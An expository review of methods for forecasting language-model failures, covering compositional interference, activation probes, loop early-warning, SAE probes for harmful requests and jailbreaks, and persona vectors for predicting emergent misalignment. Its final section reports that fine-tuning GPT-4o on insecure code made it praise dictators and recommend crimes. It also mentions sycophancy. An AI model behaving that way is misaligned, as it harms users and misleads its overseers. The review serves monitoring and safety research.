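$$\text{CI} = \max_{i \in S} \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{j \in S,\, j \neq i} |\cos(a_i, a_j)|$$

where $S$ is the set of features relevant to the task. For each feature, the formula adds up the overlaps with all the others, and CI is the largest of these sums divided by the number of features. With two features it is half the cosine, ignoring the sign, hence 0.43 at 30 degrees. With three features whose pairwise cosines are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the largest sum is 0.8 and CI is 0.27.

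Nobody has a list of a model's true features, so Lu and colleagues use activations from text that expresses one concept at a time. These activations also contain a large background component that depends on the type of prompt or task, which can obscure the angle between the concepts' directions. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular vectors of length 1, but both activations also contain the same background vector of length 3, perpendicular to both concept vectors. The cosine between the activations is then 9/10, although the cosine between the concept vectors is 0.

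They therefore group the activations into clusters and subtract each cluster's average,

$$h_c(x) = h(x) - \mu_{\gamma(x)}$$

where $\gamma(x)$ is the cluster that contains input $x$. Without this step the method fails. On two-hop questions in Llama-3.2-3B, the correlation between CI and correct answers was −0.210 with centring and +0.178 without it. The clusters differ in both their typical angles and their accuracy, so pooling them hides the negative relation that exists within each one. For that model the researchers chose the clusters by looking at plots of the activations, which leaves some room for judgement. They used an automatic clustering method for the other language models.

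Adversarial Concept Search is the task of finding combinations of concepts that are likely to make a model fail, without running the model on inputs that contain those combinations. In practice, the method needs a few such inputs. Lu and colleagues choose the layer for measuring the angles by testing which works best on a tenth of the combined examples, so someone has to write and grade those examples first.

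They score each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which is roughly the precision of the alarms averaged over every possible threshold. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about the failure rate, so that rate is the baseline for each result.

### Three tests

The first test used small transformers trained on SCAN, an artificial language in which a model turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Lu and colleagues trained models with 8 to 64 dimensions on between 4% and 80% of the distinct commands, then tested them on new ones. They represented each word by its average activation over the training commands. In each of 11 settings with enough failures to analyze, CI ranked the failures better than chance, but the gain varied a lot. One model with 12 dimensions failed on 29.7% of commands, so a random ranking would have an expected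 PR-AUC of about 0.297, and CI reached 0.459. A model with 8 dimensions failed on 23.4%, and CI reached only 0.257.

The second test used two-hop questions, such as "In what year was the author of *1984* born?" The model first answered the two parts separately, naming the author and then giving George Orwell's birth year. Lu and colleagues kept only the questions for which it got both parts right, so missing knowledge could not explain a failure on the combined question. They computed CI from the last-token activations of the two separate questions.

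| Model | Failure rate | PR-AUC | Correlation of CI with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.784 | 0.873 | −0.210 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.786 | 0.836 | −0.146 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.603 | 0.699 | −0.207 |

The third test asked for facts in ten languages other than English. Earlier research suggests that models often answer such questions by mapping them onto a representation shared between languages, retrieving the fact, and producing the answer in the target language. Lu and colleagues therefore treated "the capital of Spain, in Spanish" as a combination of a fact and a language. They took the fact's direction from the English question and represented Spanish by the directions along which activations vary most on ordinary Spanish web text, so they could compute the score without translating the question.

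In Llama-3.2-3B, CI beat a random ranking in all ten languages. The gain was largest in Dutch, with a PR-AUC of 0.419 against a failure rate of 0.219, and smallest in Korean (0.769 against 0.710). CI also beat a random ranking in all ten languages for Llama-2-7B, although the gain in Japanese was not significant. For Qwen2.5-14B, it did so in nine.

The exception was Chinese on Qwen, with a PR-AUC of 0.226 against a failure rate of 0.237. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen, which was trained on a lot of Chinese data, retrieves some facts directly in Chinese, so the angle between the English fact and the Chinese language is irrelevant. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. They offer a similar explanation for Japanese on Llama-2, which is less convincing because Meta trained that model mostly on English.

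### Groups of questions and single questions

The paper reports a correlation of −0.855 between CI and accuracy on two-hop questions in Llama-3.2-3B, though an appendix gives a magnitude of 0.885 for what seems to be the same analysis. The researchers sorted the questions by CI, divided them into bins, and correlated CI with the average accuracy of each bin. Across individual questions, the correlation was −0.210, so CI accounts for only about 4% of the variation in whether an answer is right.

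Both numbers can be correct because averaging within a bin removes almost everything else that affects an answer. Suppose accuracy rises in ten even steps from 10% in the bin with the highest CI to 30% in the bin with the lowest. The binned correlation is then −1. But most answers are wrong even in the best bin, and the correlation on single questions is only about −0.16.

The binned figure therefore shows a steady average trend, but the PR-AUC is a better guide to how useful the ranking is. For Llama's two-hop questions, average precision rose from 78% to 87%. This would help a developer decide which questions to write first, but the developer still couldn't be very confident that any particular answer would be wrong.

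Lu and colleagues also tried to predict the difficulty of whole categories, such as questions about national capitals in Japanese. Such predictions would be more useful for planning, but the results were weaker. Across the two-hop datasets, the correlation between CI and accuracy was −0.61 for Llama-3.2-3B, but it was not statistically significant for OLMo or Qwen. On held-out facts, the correlation across 20 topics in each language was significant in five of the ten languages and slightly positive in Vietnamese.

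### What else could explain the ranking

CI might measure something that makes questions hard for any model. Longer SCAN commands are harder, so Lu and colleagues compared commands with the same number of concepts. The relation mostly held, but it was weaker for commands with only two concepts. Many errors on those commands looked like confusion between operators, such as producing three jumps for "jump twice".

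They also compared CI with how often the concepts occur in the training data and how often they occur together. Of the three measures, CI correlated most strongly with correct answers in 11 of 13 settings. The correlations in those 11 settings were still small, and the strongest was −0.283.

A further check separated the effect of the training data from that of the individual model. The researchers trained models on identical data with different random starting points and kept 75 that made enough errors. They ranked each model's likely failures using its own CI scores and using those of each of the other 74. If a model's own geometry contained no extra information, its ranking would beat half of the others on average. It beat about 55%, which was statistically significant (p = 0.008). However, another model's scores did better almost as often, so much of what CI measures is probably common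 to all models trained on this data.

No comparable check exists for the large language models. Their developers rarely publish the training data, and Lu and colleagues compared CI in those tests only with a random ranking and other geometric measures of similarity. Obscure facts could both have unusual directions and be hard to recall in Hungarian. If so, a rough measure of a fact's popularity might predict failures as well as CI does. The model's confidence on the two separate questions would be another alternative that takes little compute, and it would not require running the combined question either.

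### Other geometric predictors

Other researchers have used geometry to compare whole models instead of individual inputs. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, studied image classifiers, not language models. They used only images of familiar kinds of object to try to predict how well a network's activations would work for classifying new kinds.

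They treat the activations for all images of one class as a cloud of points and measure its shape. If $N$ is the number of random directions needed to keep $P$ such clouds separable about half the time, then

$$N = \frac{P\,D}{\Psi\,(1 + R^{-2})}$$

The effective dimension $D$ is roughly the number of directions in which a cloud varies in ways that affect the classification. $R$ is the cloud's spread, and the utility $\Psi$ falls towards 0 when the network has compressed the clouds more than necessary. A low $D$ makes familiar classes easier to separate. But among networks with similar accuracy on familiar images, those with higher $D$ and $\Psi$ did better on new classes. Chou and colleagues take this to mean that the other networks had become too specialized.

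They tested these markers on 20 publicly available image models, each with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights are always more accurate on familiar images. In the 126 comparisons where the markers clearly favored one set of weights, that set did better on new datasets 92 times, or 73%. Choosing the set that was more accurate on familiar images was right only 37% of the time.

That contrast is less impressive than it looks, because always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the same 126 comparisons (67%), according to the published scores. The markers also do not help with every kind of shift. When Chou and colleagues blurred or otherwise corrupted familiar images, ordinary accuracy was the best predictor.

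An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, worked with tiny transformers and a SCAN-like language. They tested whether a simple learned operation $\star$ can compute the activation for a phrase such as "jump twice" from the activations of its parts. The average failure of this operation is the homomorphism error,

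$$\text{HE} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\Phi(e_1 \circ e_2) - \Phi(e_1) \star \Phi(e_2)\big\|^2$$

where $\Phi(e)$ is the activation for an expression $e$ and $e_1 \circ e_2$ is the combined phrase. As they inserted more meaningless words into the training commands, the error rose and accuracy on new commands fell. A curve fitted to the averages at each noise level had an $R^2$ of 0.73, although accuracy fell only from about 47% to 42%. Unlike CI, this measure requires activations for combined phrases.

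An and Du also trained models to have a lower homomorphism error, which improved their accuracy on new commands (p = 0.023). That is a stronger kind of evidence than a correlation, but hard to interpret. Their training objective defines the activation for "jump twice" as the average of the activations for "jump" and "twice", and the learned operation receives both. The operation could therefore reproduce the average exactly whether or not the model had combined the meanings. The extra training may help for some other reason.

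### Whether overlap causes the errors

The results on exact recovery are also an objection to Lu and colleagues' explanation. Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated artificial activations from known features and tested new combinations of those features. When they gave a standard decoding algorithm the true feature directions, it recovered the combinations almost perfectly at every size they tried. SAEs failed mainly because they had learned the wrong directions. So overlap does not by itself prevent a decoder from recovering a new combination.

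The cosine also ignores the length of the vectors. In the example with two features 30 degrees apart, making both vectors twice as long would cancel the doubling of the noise. Garg and colleagues prove that many features can be almost parallel and still be readable with a linear decoder. They also show that directions have to be nearly perpendicular only if the vectors that store and read the features all have lengths close to 1. To construct almost parallel features, they start with nearly perpendicular directions and add the same long vector to all of them, much like the shared background that Lu and colleagues subtract. Centring may therefore be necessary because it removes overlap that was harmless.

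Overlap can even be useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress lists of the words in passages of text. The network gave related words similar directions, so the presence of "December" helped it reconstruct "Christmas". CI counts helpful and harmful overlap alike. Lu and colleagues suggest this as a reason why accuracy on two-hop questions in OLMo and Qwen does not rise steadily within roughly the top tenth of the ranking, which is the part a developer would test first.

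On the other hand, overlap may do the most damage when features appear in new combinations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks tend to give opposite directions to features that rarely occur together. This does little harm in training because the features seldom interfere, but they would interfere fully in a test that combines them. This fits Lu and colleagues' account, but it also suggests that a concept pair's rarity in the training data could explain both the geometry and the error.

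Lu and colleagues reply to the objection that perfect recovery requires both noiseless activations and an ideal decoder, and that a real model probably has neither. They prove a limit on the damage from an imperfect linear decoder. If an ideal one has an error of at most $\varepsilon$, and each of the model's actual reading directions differs from the ideal by at most $\eta$, then the error is at most

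$$\varepsilon + \eta\, k\, \|A\|_2$$

where $k$ is the number of active features and $\|A\|_2$ grows as their directions become more similar. For two features of length 1, $\|A\|_2 = \sqrt{1 + |\cos\theta|}$. This is 1 at 90 degrees and 1.37 at 30 degrees, and it can never exceed 1.41. The theorem therefore allows only a modest increase in error for a pair of concepts, and as an upper limit it does not show that even this increase occurs.

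Noise could have a much larger effect, as the doubling at 30 degrees shows, but Lu and colleagues do not measure how much noise the activations contain. CI could still be a useful predictor even if their explanation is wrong. Researchers could test the explanation by moving the directions of two concepts apart inside a model, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the model's wrong answers become right. Lu and colleagues report no such experiment.

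## Probes that forecast failure before or during an answer

Compositional interference ranks questions before the model is asked them. Once the model has read a question, a probe can use the model's activations to estimate whether the answer will be wrong, sometimes before the model has written anything. These estimates are often good, but many come too late to prevent the failure, and some are hardly better than estimates made without looking inside the model.

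### Before the first token

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, fitted linear probes on mathematics and programming problems. The probes read the residual stream at one of the marker tokens that a chat model's software adds after the user's question, when the model has processed the whole question but has not begun to answer. Some probes predicted whether a single answer would be right, and others whether the most common of five answers would be.

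The researchers compared the probes with two classifiers that use only the text of the question, one based on weighted word counts and the other on the question's length. The table gives AUROCs for mathematics, averaged over three test sets. gpt-oss-20b is an open model from OpenAI with adjustable reasoning effort.

| Model and target | Share right | Probe | Word counts | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
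| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, single answer | 72.4% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, single answer | 80.9% | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, single answer | 52.5% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort, best of five by vote | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort, same | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort, same | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

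The probe beat both text classifiers in every row except the third, where question length was a better predictor. On programming problems the probes scored between 0.67 and 0.91, but word counts alone reached 0.86 on one model. A probe compared only with a simple baseline can therefore look better than it is. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 on problems from the same benchmark, against 0.657 for prompt length. The probe kept that score after the researchers removed the linear effect of length from the activations, but it could still have relied on the topic of the problem, which word counts would pick up.

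Lugoloobi's team also tested how well the activations represent two kinds of difficulty, difficulty for humans and difficulty for the model. They used problems from American school competitions, whose difficulty scores come from records of students' answers. A probe for this human difficulty reached a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87. A probe for the model's own success rate, estimated by sampling repeated answers, reached only 0.40 to 0.64. But the two kinds of difficulty are related rather than identical, and the probe for the model's success predicted the model's failures better than the students' results did.

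The gap widened as gpt-oss reasoned for longer. The model wrote more on problems that students find hard, even when it could solve them reliably, and the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64 as the model's accuracy rose. A small neural network used as the probe scored 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information may still be there in a form that a linear probe misses. But the evidence for the decline is thin. The 0.64 is an average over three test sets, one of which has only 30 questions. Gpt-oss got 28 of them right at high effort, so a third of the average depends on how the probe ranked two failures.

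A forecast made before the first token is also limited by chance. A model that samples its words at random can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time, and the forecast is the same for both answers. Suppose a model gets half of its questions right 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. A probe that predicted these rates exactly would have an AUROC of only 0.74 on single answers. *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) forecasts the answer's activations from the prompt and gives them to a probe fitted on real answers. This did better than probing the prompt directly in all four groups of test prompts, though in some cases only slightly, and it has the same limit.

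Knowing the success rate is enough for deciding which model should answer a question. Lugoloobi and colleagues fitted a probe for each of five options, two small models and gpt-oss at three levels of effort, and sent each question $x$ to the option with the highest value of

$$\hat{p}_i(x) - \lambda c_i$$

where $\hat{p}_i(x)$ is the predicted chance of success, $c_i$ is the average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. Take $\lambda = 0.2$, a cheap model with a cost of 0.1 and an expensive one with a cost of 1. On an easy question with predicted chances of 0.85 and 0.95, the values are 0.83 and 0.75, so the cheap model answers. On a hard one with chances of 0.30 and 0.80, they are 0.28 and 0.60, and the expensive model gets the question.

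On the MATH benchmark, this matched the 92% accuracy of gpt-oss at high effort for about 70% less money. On the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, a harder competition, it matched the best accuracy for a reported 37% less (the published costs of $1.15 and $1.75 imply 34%). The researchers tried a range of values for $\lambda$ and reported the point at which accuracy matched, so a company choosing $\lambda$ in advance might save less. Even so, a forecast that is often wrong about single answers is useful here, because sending an easy question to the expensive model costs only a little money.

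### Reading the answer itself

A predictor that also uses the answer can distinguish a good attempt from a bad one. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) introduces one called Gnosis. It takes the final-layer activations for every token of the question and answer, and the attention pattern of every head. Because answers vary in length, Gnosis first shrinks these inputs to a fixed size. Small networks then summarise the activations and the attention patterns separately, and a final one combines the summaries to estimate the probability that the answer is correct.

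Gnosis adds about 5 million weights to an otherwise unchanged model. Ghasemabadi and Niu trained a separate version for each of several models, using answers to about 14,000 mathematics problems and 40,000 trivia questions that a program could mark. For the largest model, gpt-oss-20b, generating the answers and training the predictor cost about $25.

On Qwen3-1.7B, Gnosis had an AUROC of 0.95 on mathematics, 0.87 on trivia and 0.80 on MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions. A probe that read only the last token of the answer scored 0.86, 0.71 and 0.69 on the same tasks. The entropy of the model's output, a standard measure of its uncertainty, scored 0.79, 0.64 and 0.73, beating the single-token probe only on MMLU-Pro.

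The researchers also compared Gnosis with three external judges, separate models that read and assess the answer. Two were reward models with 8 billion weights each, trained to score answer quality. The third was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger Google model that newer ones have since replaced.

| Test | Qwen3-4B-Instruct: Gnosis | Qwen3-4B-Instruct: Gemini | gpt-oss-20b: Gnosis | gpt-oss-20b: Gemini |
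|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Gnosis was clearly better for the small Qwen model, but Gemini did better in two of the three comparisons on gpt-oss. Gnosis needs far less computation. It took about 25 milliseconds to assess an answer with a limit of 24,000 tokens, compared with nearly 2.5 seconds for one of the reward models.

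Gnosis can also assess an unfinished answer. On mathematics, its accuracy after 40% of the answer was close to its accuracy at the end. However, the 40% point can be located only once the answer is finished, which limits this result as evidence of early warning. Ghasemabadi and Niu also did not mark where the error occurred in each wrong answer, so Gnosis may have predicted errors before they occurred, detected errors already made, or just responded to the question's difficulty.

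*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) separates the quality of an answer from the difficulty of the question in a looped model, which passes each token through the same layers several times. A probe used activations from the first 48 tokens of answers that had not yet stated a result. Across all questions, it added only about 0.05 to the AUROC of a baseline that used token probabilities and simple features of the question. The more informative test used 73 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer to the same question, so difficulty could not help. The probe ranked 74% of these pairs correctly (95% interval 64% to 83%) and the baseline 52%, which suggests that the activations carried some information about the particular attempt.

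### Warning before a loop begins

Ghasemabadi and Niu left out any response that had no valid final answer, which excludes a common failure in which a model repeats itself until it runs out of tokens. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied these loops in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Apertus-8B, a Swiss open model. They drew ten responses from each model to each of 3,630 prompts, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. They used a language model to quote the passage where the loop began in every response that reached the limit, and people checked all of these passages in the test data.

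The onset of a loop is the first token of the repeating pattern's first appearance. An alarm counts as a warning only if it comes before the onset. The warning window is the 256 tokens just before the onset, and warning coverage is the share of tokens in these windows that the detector flags.

A detector's timing depends on its threshold, because with a low enough threshold it would flag every response from the start. The researchers therefore set a false-alarm budget, the largest share of healthy responses that may trigger an alarm at any point. They lowered the threshold on validation data until the share of false alarms reached the budget, then kept it fixed for the test. The main results use a budget of 5%.

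AUROC ignores timing because it usually scores a whole response by its highest token score. Suppose two detectors give these scores to a response that starts looping at token 600 and to a healthy one:

| | Token 200 | Token 400 | Token 600 | Token 800 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A, looping response | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Detector B, looping response | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
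| Both detectors, healthy response | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Both have an AUROC of 1, since the looping response has the higher maximum. With a threshold of 0.5, however, A raises the alarm 200 tokens before the loop starts and B raises it 200 tokens after.

De Negri and colleagues found the same thing with real probes. On Apertus, the AUROC stayed above 0.96 at every layer, but warning coverage was seven times as high at the best layer as at the worst. Even a rule that raises an alarm only at the token limit had an AUROC of 0.999. Across 27 ways of training a probe, the rankings by AUROC and by warning coverage were only weakly correlated (rank correlation 0.33).

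Medicine has had this problem too. The researchers cite an evaluation of a commercial sepsis alarm that had an AUROC of 0.87 over all its predictions, but 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, for predictions made before doctors had begun to test for or treat an infection. The alarm seems to have relied on signs that doctors already suspected an infection.

De Negri and colleagues trained their probes to start responding 256 tokens before a loop begins, to get earlier alarms. The table shows the results for plain linear probes. The random alarms flag tokens by chance within the same budget, and their column includes only the loops on which they fired.

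| Model | Responses that loop | First alarm before onset | Same for random alarms | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 3.2% | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral-7B | 8.6% | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

The researchers also trained small adjustments to the layers below the probe, which requires running those layers a second time. With these adjustments, the median warning on Apertus came as much as 232 tokens before the loop began. Warning coverage more than doubled on every model, but the share of loops with a warning rose only slightly, because many of the extra flags fell on responses that already had one. On Mistral, the median warning still came after the loop began. The signs of a coming loop may be weak in that model, or absent until the loop begins.

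A 5% budget also produces many false alarms when loops are rare. Of 1,000 responses from Apertus, about 32 would loop, and the plain probe would warn of 21 of them in advance. It would also flag about 54 healthy responses. An operator who stopped the model at every alarm would interrupt more than two healthy responses for each loop caught in advance. Lowering the budget would reduce these interruptions, but the probe would also catch fewer loops in advance.

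Predicting a loop may not be much more useful than detecting it soon after it starts. A typical loop on Apertus wastes about 3,300 tokens if nobody stops it. A simple rule that looks for repeated phrases caught 99% of the loops, typically 187 tokens after the onset, which would avoid more than 90% of the waste. Advance warning would matter more for a failure that does harm as soon as it starts, such as writing dangerous instructions. De Negri and colleagues designed their method for any failure with a clear onset, but so far they have applied it only to loops.

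It is also unclear how much the warnings depend on signs of a loop and how much on the length of the response. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually begin after most healthy responses have ended, so length alone is a warning sign. The probes also gave less early warning on competitive programming and medical questions, which the researchers had kept out of training. Only 20% of alarms on Llama and 12% on Mistral came before the loop began, although the probes still detected nearly every loop.

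### Whether the forecast needs activations

Mi's team tried to predict errors without using activations at all. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, used only the probabilities that a model gives to the words of the prompt as it reads them. Their main measure is surprisal,

$$-\log_2 P(t_i \mid t_{<i})$$

where $t_i$ is a token and $t_{<i}$ is everything before it. A token with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3. They added the model's uncertainty at each position and two related measures, and fitted a classifier on the averages and maximums over the sentence.

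The tasks were to decide whether a phrase is literal or figurative, as with idioms and metaphors, or whether a noun stands for something associated with it ("glass" for wine). The researchers expected that a model which finds a phrase surprising is more likely to misread it. They report F1, which combines precision $P$ with the share of errors caught, $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The table compares their features with a simple baseline, the average log probability of the words, on three of the five datasets. Both columns give F1 as a percentage, with a small neural network as the classifier.

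| Model | Dataset | Average log probability | Surprisal and related features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Idioms | 85.3 | 84.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Metaphors | 89.2 | 89.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Nouns | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Idioms | 0.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Metaphors | 0.0 | 20.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Nouns | 9.5 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Idioms | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Metaphors | 0.0 | 26.1 |
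| Qwen2.5-14B | Nouns | 0.0 | 33.5 |

The high scores for the smallest model mean little, because a classifier that always predicts an error gets an F1 of 99% when the model is wrong 98% of the time. That is probably what happened on the nouns, where every baseline had the same score. The larger models make fewer errors, and for them the features were a real improvement on a baseline that caught almost none of them. Restricting the measurements to the phrase in question raised the scores for Qwen2.5-14B on these datasets to between 28% and 40%. These scores are still weak, and the method requires someone to mark the phrase first.

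Mi and colleagues did not compare their method with a probe on the same questions, so their results do not show whether activations would have done better. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured how much activations add to a good baseline that uses information from the model's output. On multiple-choice questions, adding activations raised the AUROC by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. On a task about whether an identifier exists in a database, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004, but the baseline there was already close to perfect.

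How much activations help also depends on what the probe predicts. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations improved the prediction of correct answers by at most 3 percentage points over the best baseline built from the prompt, which was within the noise, but improved the prediction of whether the model would refuse or invent an answer by 7.4 points. This difference makes sense because the model itself determines whether it refuses, so its activations must contain that decision by the time it starts to answer. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, and a model that has learned a false claim may contain no sign that the claim is false.

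### SAE features against plain probes

Interpretability researchers had another reason to hope that activations would be useful. If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits activations into meaningful features, a probe that uses only a few of those features should need less data and rely less on accidental patterns. In 2025, two teams tested this by comparing SAE probes with plain probes, which use the raw activations.

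Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, each with a yes-or-no property for a probe to detect, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline made the front page. Few of the properties were model failures, but the comparison applies to any probe. For each dataset, they picked the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, then trained a classifier on them.

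For each dataset, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data, since trying many SAE versions and reporting the best test result could have favoured the SAE. They then compared test results with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of data, an SAE probe was picked for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. SAE probes also did not help on average when training examples were scarce or when one answer was much rarer than the other, and they did worse than plain probes when some of the labels were wrong.

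They also generalised worse. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English text, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French. The feature did not activate on the French phrase at all. A human reader would have labelled the feature "living rooms" and expected it to work in any language.

An earlier study from Anthropic found a small advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the plain probe in that comparison was too weak. Their own SAE probes beat plain ones on only 2.2% of datasets when both read just the last token. That share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use the maximum strength of each feature anywhere in the text, then fell to 8.7% when the plain probes could also draw on every token through a learned weighting.

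Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested probes for a property closer to safety, whether a user's request is harmful. They trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts, some with jailbreaks, then tested them on other datasets with new jailbreaks. The plain probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. No single SAE feature could separate harmful from harmless requests, even in the training data. Combinations of about 20 features could, but did clearly worse than the plain probe on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half of that gap.

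Part of the explanation is that an SAE loses some of the information in the activations. A plain probe's AUROC on the new prompts was about 0.04 to 0.05 lower when it was fitted on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals. SAEs may also learn the wrong features, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues found in their artificial data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of four current SAE designs. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations.

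SAE features helped find faults in the data. DeepMind's team noticed that a feature that responded to question marks was one of the best at recognising harmless prompts, because none of the harmful examples were questions. They fixed this fault before fitting the probes, which probably helped the plain probe in the comparison. Kantamneni's team used SAEs to find similar faults, but could also find them by looking at the text that most strongly activated a plain probe.

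SAEs may find real features despite these poor results. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued in reply to the DeepMind team that even a perfect set of features might not make a better classifier. Harmful intent could depend on many concepts, and restricting a probe to 20 of them would then make it worse. He thought a fairer test would have people read the feature descriptions and remove the irrelevant features. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something like this on three datasets, with a language model reading the descriptions. It helped on two of them, but by much less than the SAE probes had lost on the unfamiliar text.

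### A score without a reason

Marks also argued that using a plain probe only to classify should not count as interpretability. Researchers who do this have found a direction in the activations that correlates with failure, but they haven't tried to find out what it represents or how the model uses it. SAE probes are at least easier to inspect. In *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), an SAE probe for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was less accurate than a plain probe, but it relied on a handful of features that the researchers could examine individually.

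A probe's failure score can flag a wrong answer without identifying the mistake. In an example from *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B solved a word problem as though a week had 30 days, and rated its confidence in the solution at five out of five. A probe on its activations gave the solution a failure score of 0.932, compared with 0.004 for a correct solution to another problem. Someone still has to read the solution to find that the number of days in a week is wrong.

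Without knowing why a probe works, it is also hard to tell where it will stop working. Probes fitted on mathematics had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.55 on science questions, hardly better than guessing. Probes fitted on the science questions did better, so the activations did contain a usable signal there, but in a different direction. The researchers could not have predicted this from the probes' results on mathematics. The web-agent probe likewise lost much of its accuracy when only the layout of the prompt changed.

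## Forecasting faults that training will introduce

The probes described so far examine a model whose weights are fixed. But developers often keep training their models, which can introduce faults that earlier tests could not have found. Engineers would like to predict these faults from the training data, or at least from the first changes in the activations, before the model misbehaves.

Most of the research concerns a fault called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. This behavior mostly disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

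### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in activation space for a character trait such as sycophancy or "evil". Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in 2025, and Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the steps. Researchers write one set of prompts that tells the model to show the trait and another that tells it to do the opposite. A second model scores the answers, and the researchers discard any that are incoherent or do not show the intended behaviour. They average the activations at one layer over the tokens of the remaining answers, separately for each set, and subtract:

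$$v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}$$

About a hundred answers per trait are enough. Steering the model along $v$ then makes it show the trait.

The same vector can score training data before anyone trains on it. The score, called the projection difference, is

$$s = v \cdot \left[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\right]$$

where $x$ is a question, $y$ is the answer in the training data, $y'$ is the answer the model would give on its own, and $a$ is the activation for each. Suppose activations have only two dimensions and the sycophancy vector is $(0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1:

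| | Activation, training answer | Activation, own answer | Projection, training answer | Projection, own answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | (3, 4) | (2, 1) | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Question 2 | (4, 5) | (4, 4.5) | 6.4 | 6.0 | 0.4 |

Question 1 is the greater concern. The training answer to question 2 is more sycophantic, but the model already answers that question in much the same way, so training on it should change little. A developer can use these scores to rank examples, or average them to compare datasets (the average here is 1.7).

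Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, derive the projection difference as a rough approximation to an influence function, which estimates how a model would change if one training example counted for more. For the activation along $v$, the influence is

$$\nabla_\theta f_v(x_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

where $f_v$ is the activation along $v$ on a test prompt, $L(z)$ is the loss on training example $z$, and $H$ describes the curvature of the loss. To get the projection difference, one has to replace $H$ with the identity matrix, and do the same with a second matrix that connects the test prompt to the training example. The test prompt then drops out. The score therefore ignores whether a lesson learned from a medical question will affect an answer about politics, which is the very thing that makes emergent misalignment surprising.

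Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using datasets in which half the examples were bad. They ranked the examples, removed the highest-scoring ones, trained again and measured how "evil" the model's answers were. The projection difference did better than influence functions on bad medical advice and misaligned opinions, which resemble the questions used to test for evil, and it took about an eighth of the time. It was less reliable than influence functions on wrong solutions to mathematics problems. A simpler score, which leaves out the model's own answer, sometimes failed completely on these problems. Forecasts would be most valuable in cases like this, because few people would expect training on wrong solutions to make a model evil.

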